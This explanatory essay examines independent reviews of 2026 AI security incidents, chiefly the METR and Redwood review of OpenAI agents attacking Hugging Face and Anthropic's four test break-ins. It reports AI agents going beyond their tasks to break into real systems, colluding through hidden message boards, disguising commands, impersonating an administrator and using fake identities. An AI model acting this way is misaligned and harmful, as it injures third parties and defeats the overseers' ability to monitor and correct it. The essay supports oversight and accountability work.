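# Independent reviews of security incidents at AI developers, and why they are often late

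## What an independent incident review is, and which AI incidents have had one

An independent incident review is an examination of a security failure by people outside the company responsible, who study the evidence and reach their own conclusions. The practice is new among companies that build AI models, and one case from the summer of 2026 has shaped it most. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when about 700 of the AI agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were behind it, and OpenAI claimed responsibility on July 21 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI then let in three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of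 the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises reading the agents' records and questioning staff. METR published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own.

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, issuing commands, reading the results and choosing its next step. Testers normally confine it to a sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to have no route to anyone else's systems. A transcript lists the agent's actions and their results during one run. It sometimes also includes the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as text while it works.

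After an ordinary break-in, investigators have to infer the intruder's purpose from traces on the victim's machines. When the intruder is an AI agent, there are also transcripts of its reasoning, held by the developer, the company that builds and runs the model. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, most of them very long, which only OpenAI could have supplied. However, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that models do not always put into words everything that drives their behaviour.

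### What counts as a security incident

A security incident is unauthorized access to systems or data. Sometimes outsiders break into a developer's systems to steal account keys or the model itself. Sometimes a developer's own model breaks into someone else's systems, as happened to Hugging Face. A developer that has been broken into has strong reason to find out how the intruder got in, but less reason to publish what it finds. When a developer's model broke into another organization, the developer is investigating its own product, and the injured party can inspect only its own side of the event. This kind of incident also raises the question of why the model did it and whether it would do it again.

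Some cases fit neither description. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's claim that it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated predominantly by AI, an espionage campaign it had detected that September. The spies were using Claude against other people. Nobody had broken into Anthropic, and Claude had not strayed from a test, so the case is product misuse rather than the kind of incident discussed here. The Hugging Face affair is harder to classify because OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which made the company both a victim and the developer of the intruder.

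### How a review differs from its neighbours

A post-mortem is the developer's own published account of an incident and its causes. By Forlini's count, OpenAI's ran to 37 pages and the METR and Redwood report to 91. The longer report does not verify the shorter one. OpenAI's post-mortem covered the company's failure to notice the attack for a week and its changes to monitoring and containment, neither of which METR and Redwood examined. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and METR states that confirming the post-mortem's claims was outside their remit.

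In a pre-release evaluation, testers give a new model set tasks to estimate what it can do, or is inclined to do, before the public gets it. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 in this way, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, which covered more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Those figures are rates of behaviour under test conditions, whereas an incident review has to explain a single real event in an environment that nobody designed for testing.

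In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a company's practices with a written standard, such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company can pass in good faith and still suffer a break-in the following week. In a government investigation, such as the one Italy's data-protection authority opened into ChatGPT in 2023, the state can compel answers and impose penalties. METR and Redwood had no such powers, so OpenAI could refuse their requests for data.

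Outsiders also get deep access to developers when no incident has prompted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A lighter review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Readers can easily mistake both pieces for incident reviews because they are independent and come from the organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack, but neither establishes anything about a particular break-in.

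### Who does the reviewing

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and examines developers' claims about safety. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but accepts access to models and free use of them. In the Hugging Face review, METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, which it needed because a team of three could not have read the transcripts unaided.

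Redwood Research is an AI safety research organisation whose staff often work alongside METR's. Greenblatt joined the Hugging Face review as a contractor to METR. In a later exercise, listed in METR's publication list, *Updates*, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Few people do this work, and they know the developers well.

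The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Irregular is a company that developers hire to test models by building and running simulated cyberattacks. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and usually has to report within 48 to 72 hours. Neither is a detached observer of the incidents described below, because one occurred in the institute's own testing and Irregular built the environments from which several models reached the open internet.

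### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face gave the first public account of the attack on its systems, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. On July 29 it published a technical post-mortem, which Forlini found more specific than OpenAI's because it included lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's own machines. The post-mortem was valuable outside evidence, and it let METR check when the agents lost access. But Hugging Face could hardly tell from its own machines what had happened inside OpenAI's test. The METR and Redwood review explained part of that, and it remains the clearest example of a completed outside examination of a break-in by a developer's own models.

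Even so, it covered only part of the incident. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff had said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR lists both as out of scope, along with the question of whether agents used the same message board to attack other targets. The agents had at least one other victim, a customer of the cloud provider Modal, whose computing environment they entered and used as a route to the internet. The public still depends largely on OpenAI for information about these parts of the incident.

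OpenAI's disclosure of its incidents prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but there was because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

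- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked it in four separate runs. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for software in the Python language. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's scanner, whose credentials the model then used.
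- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In this case, the developer's account was almost the only one possible. Anthropic had by then reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Journalists could do little more than relay the company's version, and even that required care. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped" from anything.

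Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its account. While collecting transcripts for METR's outside review, it had found a batch that its first search missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had not yet published its review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no others of similar severity. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to act as their makers intend. By September, it attributed them to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

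Irregular sees the matter differently. Its post concentrates on the evaluation with the unlucky company name, and argues that nothing notable can be learned from this incident about any particular model's behaviour, because the real site was poorly defended and most leading models could have broken into it. Irregular also says the model was given the internal addresses where it should find its target, and that in a handful of runs it went elsewhere without being told to. Anthropic says that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where its target is does not tell it which other systems are off limits. But each company has an interest in where the fault lies, and an outsider with access to the prompts and transcripts could judge how much each omission mattered.

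Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR, an outside organization, to investigate all four break-ins, with access to transcripts and employees. No report from that investigation appears to have come out by early December 2026. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

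Some people investigated without waiting for access. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that a member of an online group that hunts for traces of AI agents on the open web identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded as `mlflow-ui`, which Anthropic had not named in July. The finding independently confirmed a detail of the incident. Public traces like this can show what a model left behind, but they are a poor guide to why it acted. An outsider needs the transcript to study that, and in September Anthropic released the one from the Mythos 5 run for anyone to analyse.

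The UK institute's incident also involved Mythos 5, but it happened during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The institute, rather than Anthropic, first reported it, saying on August 4 that the model had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic said in August that it was analysing this incident together with its own and planned to work with METR on an independent review. But its September assessment left the institute's case for later, and the agreement with METR it describes covers the other four incidents. It is unclear whether anyone outside the two organisations will examine this one.

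Much less is public about Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and repeats the outlet's earlier description of the summer's events as three breaches at three labs with one vendor. Irregular confirms that its faulty evaluation affected "a few" customers, who made their own disclosures, but does not name them. METR's list of publications from October 6 to November 5 includes reviews of Anthropic's risk report and the test of OpenAI's monitoring, but no review of an incident at any developer.

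The well-known cases are a fraction of the total. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 earlier cases in which leading developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or passed off fake results as real. Many may not be security incidents, since an agent can fake a result without breaking into anything. Still, the figure gives some idea of how rarely an outsider gets even six days to examine a case.

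### Break-ins by outsiders

Conventional intrusions have drawn less of this attention. The Next Web mentions that unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. As Anthropic describes it, its agreement with METR covers the incidents in which Claude was the intruder, but not this one.

METR is an evaluator, not a developer, but it holds developers' confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one of them, in March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available AI models through METR's account. METR investigated both incidents with security consultants it hired, and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. By the definitions above, this is a post-mortem, even with the consultants' help. It may well be accurate, and a stolen key may not warrant more, but readers have to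 take METR's word for it, as they do with a developer's post-mortem.

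## Deciding which incidents need an outside review, and choosing the reviewer

OpenAI itself decided that outsiders should examine the Hugging Face attack and invited METR to do it. A company responsible for an incident is a poor judge of whether it needs an outside review and who should conduct one. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR published a proposal for handling future cases, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is something a model tends to do, not just something it can do.

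METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least closely review the developer's own.

METR sorts the questions into two groups. The first is about the extent and character of the behaviour: which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether they deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about the cause. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and to establish whether the behaviour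 appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

Questions about cause are much harder for an outsider to answer. A transcript can show an agent deciding to fool an automated scorer, but not where the inclination came from. METR therefore asks to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, to get complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, and to interview staff. It also wants to search the training data with classifiers, which are AI models given written instructions to pick out a certain kind of event. They could show how often something similar had happened during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs. These tests would be expensive with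 a large model, and probably only the developer could do them.

METR concedes that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face review was closer to the narrower kind. It addressed seven questions, and METR called its answers preliminary.

### Which incidents are serious enough

The obvious cases to choose from are the 44 earlier incidents that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented in May 2026. In some of them, agents gave themselves extra permissions or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information for the report.

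Forty-four incidents is a manageable number, but the true total is probably far larger. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their advanced models got past monitors and guardrails. These incidents come from internal safety tests that encourage such behaviour, and most are not known to have caused tangible harm. The two figures therefore measure different things, and nobody outside the companies can say how many of the tens of thousands would belong on METR's list. Outsiders can't examine them all. The Hugging Face review took three people six days on site, or at most 18 person-days. At that rate, 10,000 incidents would take one person working 250 days a year about 720 years.

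METR (2026) already grades incidents on two scales that could be used to set a threshold. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and limits its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or choosing a method because it was less likely to be detected. The Hugging Face attack would score high on both. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent successfully disguised some of the commands it ran.

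The word "knowingly" makes overreach hard to grade. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. If the model sincerely believed the company was part of the exercise, the incident scores low on overreach, even though the company's credentials were just as exposed. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its account of how far its models had explained away signs that their targets were real. The grade for overreach is supposed to trigger an investigation, but it may depend on what that investigation finds.

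It is also hard to judge whether a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful act is not enough to prove it. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, so an outside review can turn up evidence against misalignment as well as for it.

A usable threshold would rest on facts that someone can establish in the first day or two, such as whether an agent entered someone else's real system or tampered with the records of its own actions. Either could be enough for a short outside review, and the long investigation into training would be reserved for cases where the short one doesn't settle the cause. An incident that the victim noticed before the developer did should probably count too, since it means the developer's monitoring failed. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would all qualify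 because the targets were real.

People can still disagree about whether an incident meets these tests. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI did not consider any of the actions breaches. If the rule had required an outside review for unauthorized access, OpenAI would have been deciding whether its own incident qualified.

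A threshold also doesn't help with incidents that outsiders never hear about. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They impersonated its administrator with a username that replaced one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic character. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. In a letter dated September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities. A complete log that outsiders could inspect would help more here than a carefully designed threshold.

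### Four kinds of reviewer

The right reviewer depends partly on what you think went wrong. One critic told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind these incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On that view, the review needs people who can examine a company's engineering and management. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, told the magazine that agents had repeatedly chosen useful-looking routes that their operators had not authorized. If that is the main problem, the review needs people who can study a model. The Hugging Face attack supports both views. OpenAI gave its agents a shared package repository that did not keep users apart, and the agents used it to organize an attack that nobody had requested.

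Four kinds of body could plausibly do the work.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Legal power | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation nonprofit, such as METR | Model behaviour and transcripts | May refuse fees, but needs developers' goodwill | None | Small teams |
| Commercial forensic firm | Logs, servers and stolen credentials | The client pays | None | Can grow with demand |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Testing of advanced models | No commercial stake, but relies on developers' cooperation | None to compel a developer | Depends on public funding |
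| Statutory board | Would have to hire or borrow it | Needs no invitation | Could compel documents and testimony | No such board for AI in the United States |

A forensic firm reconstructs a break-in from the traces left on machines. METR used this kind of outside help after its key was stolen, when its security consultant, Calif, validated METR's findings and separately assessed the damage. Such a firm can usually establish how an intruder got in, but it has no special insight into why a model acted as it did.

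Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want a statutory federal board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The new board could compel evidence and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open investigations only on clear triggers and limit them to the incident, and some confidential information would have legal protection.

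On paper this is the best arrangement, because it combines METR's expertise with powers that METR lacks. But Congress would have to create the board, and recent policy has moved away from such boards. In January 2025, the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats.

A new board would also have to recruit from the same small group of researchers, and money alone may not solve the shortage. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it still struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

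Some investigators work without the developer's involvement, so they need nobody's permission but can't see the transcripts. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects reports of agent activity on the public internet, several of them by volunteers. One report from October describes models from three developers trying to get past websites' bot checks, but doesn't establish that any succeeded. Another describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers, but doesn't identify the model or who was running it.

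### Fees, credits, shares, jobs and future access

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees from developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a different arrangement, in which Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator with ongoing access agreed before any incident. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it has had other business with Accenture since at least December 2025, when they announced a partnership that includes a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

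Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A fee doesn't necessarily corrupt a review, since financial auditors take fees too. But if Accenture published something damaging about Anthropic, it would risk more than the evaluation contract.

Free computing credits are harder to judge. METR could not spend its roughly $400,000 of OpenAI credits on salaries, and they were worth less than 1% of the commitments it had raised in six months, so it could presumably have paid for the computing itself. METR's technical dependence on OpenAI matters more. OpenAI let METR query its models at what METR calls unusually high rates, and a less cooperative company could stall a review by leaving the normal limits in place. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*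 notes that METR's analysis also relied on OpenAI models similar to those involved in the incident.

Shares in the developer would be a more serious conflict, because their owner loses money if a review does the company lasting damage. A reviewer might own some from an earlier job there. The note on payment in the opening pages of METR's Hugging Face report covers fees and credits, but not shares. Reviewers could easily add a sentence about shares, and it should cover each person on the team as well as the organisation.

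Many people in this field have previously worked at AI developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and such experience presumably helps a reviewer know what to ask for. Moves from reviewing to developers are more worrying, because a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to soften criticism of it. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim compares AI companies' recruitment of outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and industry, and writes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, politics or philosophy. A compulsory waiting period before reviewers could take such jobs would help, although it might put off some of the few people who can do the work.

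People also move between the reviewing organisations. Greenblatt, of Redwood, joined METR's team for the Hugging Face review, so METR and Redwood produced one set of conclusions rather than two separate checks.

METR acknowledges the remaining conflict of interest, which is that it depends on developers for future access. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that the team knew its report might discourage developers from involving outsiders in serious incidents again. METR writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

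The admission is candid, but outside readers cannot tell which passages came out softer, or by how much. The motive is not purely selfish, because a harsh report might lead the next developer to refuse all outside reviewers, and the public would then learn less. But the same reasoning applies to every review, and it always favours the developer. Any reviewer that needs an invitation faces this pressure, however it is funded, whereas a board with subpoena power would not.

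Embedded evaluators would not need a new invitation for each incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for them on the grounds that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is good, although Apollo has an interest in it because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. But an evaluator with a permanent position at a developer could lose that position, so the pressure METR describes may become continuous.

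### When a possible reviewer is part of the incident

Irregular would normally be a sensible choice to examine a cyber evaluation that had gone wrong, but it had built the environments from which Claude reached the internet, and it investigated its own part. Irregular says it reviewed the relevant logs, disabled the affected evaluation and is still conducting a deeper audit, but it names no outside reviewer. It also held back its account until the customers concerned had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. That was courteous, but only Irregular could compare all the customers' runs.

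Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but an outsider would need its logs to check that. METR's agreement is with Anthropic, however, and a reviewer who heard only from Anthropic would get one side of the misunderstanding over internet access. Developers could prevent this by requiring their testing contractors to preserve logs and answer a reviewer's questions. Irregular itself recommends agreeing in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts.

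The UK AI Security Institute's case is more awkward because the institute is the kind of body that might otherwise do the reviewing. Moody reports that in the institute's own testing, agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access to something. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was intentionally running without its cyber safeguards. A reviewer would have to ask whether those decisions were reasonable, and neither the institute nor Anthropic can answer that convincingly about itself.

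METR, which Anthropic proposed in August, would be a better choice but not a perfect one, since it works with the institute on other matters. A forensic firm with no business with either party could establish what the agents did, and METR could analyze the model's reasoning. Someone other than the institute or Anthropic should appoint both. A party to an incident often knows more about it than anyone else and should give evidence, but it should not lead the review or choose who does. By that standard, OpenAI should not have chosen METR either.

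METR could fail to satisfy this rule because it runs its own evaluations. At the end of August, it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during those evaluations, and it promised a more detailed update.

### When the reviewer has been hacked

A reviewer collects material that a thief would want. METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and puts information about developers' internal incidents in the highest, along with model architectures and release dates. Its disclosure of August 31, 2026 is therefore relevant to whether developers can trust it with their evidence.

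In the March theft, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running agents on a personal server. The researcher had built the application with AI-generated code, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site, prompted an agent to reveal its key, and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because heavy use and strange errors are routine in its evaluations. The credits were also free, so there was no natural limit on spending.

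METR came closer to losing confidential material in May. While attackers were probing its systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive model output that METR had put in the database by accident. METR took the vulnerable part offline after a tip-off about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug, and METR believes the attackers never did.

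None of this disqualifies METR, which has since hired a security lead and tightened its rules on using outside machines. Developers that have had breaches can't reasonably expect a reviewer to have had none. But a developer could reasonably cite the episode to justify requiring reviewers to work on its premises and take no transcripts away, which lets the developer control when they can work. A reviewer could respond better to this concern if, before any incident, an outside firm had tested its security and the developer had seen the results.

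METR was also slow to disclose the March theft publicly. It alerted the affected AI company while responding to the theft, but published its account at least five months after the theft began. Several AI companies read the text before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response to their feedback.

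## Agreeing the scope and the access

Before a review can start, the reviewers and the developer must agree on its scope and on access. The scope is the questions, dates and systems the review covers. Access covers the data the reviewers can read, the staff they can interview, the models they can run and where they work. Restricting either one can make the other less useful. Thousands of transcripts are of little use if the agreed dates leave out the worst of the incident, and reviewers can hardly explain why a model misbehaved if they may not run it or look at its training.

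A developer has ordinary reasons to keep the scope and the access narrow. Its staff are busy with the incident, someone has to prepare every extra dataset, and the records contain details that competitors would want. But the developer also knows better than the reviewers where the embarrassing material is, which gives it an advantage when they negotiate the terms.

### The OpenAI agreement of July 29

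METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and began work in its offices that evening. They could investigate seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, use them only for testing, or intend them for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order did they take them?
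4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change during the incident?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and if so, how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The first six questions resemble ones in the proposal that METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh question turned out to be a good one, though a suspicious reader might think OpenAI wanted to blame the test instead of the model. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

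METR had also proposed investigating whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left out these questions, although they have the most bearing on whether something similar will happen again. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

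The exclusions stopped METR from following up on some of what it learned. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain why they took assignments from strangers on a message board, but METR could not look into it. OpenAI also said that the model behind most of the attack was a research model, not intended for production. METR could not investigate whether such a model might still influence OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for them.

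### The choice of dates

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the shared package repository, that day. The agreement did not allow METR to check whether this was the first time. OpenAI chose July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts METR read both support this date.

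The formal period was 18 days, but almost all the data METR reviewed came from the last seven. The earlier days contained what METR calls precursor activity, and its report discusses them only briefly.

These are reasonable dates for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude the earlier message boards and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Some of METR's datasets ran past July 13, but METR cut off its graphs at that date because the later activity was out of scope.

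The end date also made it harder to verify evidence from inside the period. According to OpenAI, by July 19 the agents had administrator permissions on a computer cluster running Artifactory. OpenAI copied the message board the following day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

### What OpenAI provided and what it did not

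| Material | What METR and Redwood got |
|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' reasoning |
| Agents' messages to one another | 1.2 million entries from the main message board |
| OpenAI's internal systems | No direct access, but they could request more data |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind about 5% of the agents involved | Free use, eventually without its cyber safeguards |
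| The research model behind about 95% of the agents involved | No use |
| Exact times of individual actions | Twenty, for checking METR's own estimates |

The most serious gap in access was the research model. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out the experiments from which METR could have learned the most about why the agents acted as they did.

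Anthropic's work on its own break-ins, which used resampling, gives some idea of what METR missed. In resampling, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made this harder to believe, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's internal research model had stopped on its own in the original incident but continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

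Nobody could have learned either of these things by reading the original transcripts. Such experiments helped lead Anthropic to revise its July account. METR based its answer about the agents' reasoning largely on what the agents had written, and it could not test those statements on the main model involved. OpenAI could perhaps have offered a compromise, such as supervised use of an isolated copy for a few days. Future agreements should at least require the developer to preserve the model in a form that reviewers can run.

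Some other access problems were more mundane. METR wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, but the model's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, initially caused problems. OpenAI then provided a version without them, which METR calls crucial for its work. The high usage limits also came late. OpenAI allowed METR 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. When a review is short, the two sides should test the tools before it begins.

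### Six days in OpenAI's offices

The original plan was for two days of work, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI invited the reviewers back on August 5 and 6 to clear up how it had put the datasets together, and again on August 15 and 16 to work with a fuller set of transcripts. The reviewers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

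This rule protects the developer from leaks, but it also prevents reviewers from going back to the evidence once they have left. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that the team stayed until 10 each night and understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. METR also could not repeat some of its earlier experiments on the fuller dataset when it finally arrived. With remote access or more days, the team could have returned to a transcript when a later discovery changed its meaning.

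OpenAI deserves credit for the two extra visits. Under the original plan, METR would have left with a selection of about 285 transcripts and an account of the incident that it later revised substantially. But OpenAI could have declined to invite the team back, so an agreement would be safer if it gave reviewers the right to return when they find a gap in the data.

### Criticism of the boundaries, and the replies

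The New York Times reported that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to the single week of the attack. The formal period was longer, but METR was able to study only about a week of it closely. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the review covered a small part of what went on and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Shlegeris has little reason to be hostile to the review, since Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three people who carried it out.

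He has a strong case. The agents got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained secret keys and credentials, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. The agreement limited the outside review to the part of the incident for which Hugging Face was already a witness, and excluded the break-in at OpenAI, for which the public has only OpenAI's account.

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, disputes that AI companies need special protection. She argues that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose owners also care about their intellectual property. This is a good answer to a developer that refuses all access, but it doesn't settle how much a team with no legal powers could have obtained from OpenAI in July.

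OpenAI's reasons for the dates make sense for a review of the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't explain why the review had to be limited to that attack. One possible reason is that OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation while METR was on site. Outsiders would have struggled to assess an unfinished investigation or fixes that OpenAI was still planning, but the agreement could have scheduled a second stage to assess them later.

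OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth than METR's report covers its week. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had supported the publication of METR's report, that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry", and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

METR also defends the review as an "excellent precedent". It argues that independent researchers are most valuable early on, and points out that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made its staff available at an unusually busy time. OpenAI had also agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, which is why outsiders can criticise those terms.

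METR is right that this review was far better than none. But as a precedent, it could help developers narrow future reviews as much as it helps reviewers obtain them. A company could invite outsiders in for two days, choose the dates, exclude its own infrastructure from the review and say it was following OpenAI's example. The parts worth copying are the early invitation, the unredacted transcripts and the freedom to describe the terms.

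### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The stated terms of the agreement that Anthropic announced in September 2026, which covers its four break-ins, are considerably more generous. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, whereas OpenAI first offered two days. Anthropic says that METR will have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR.

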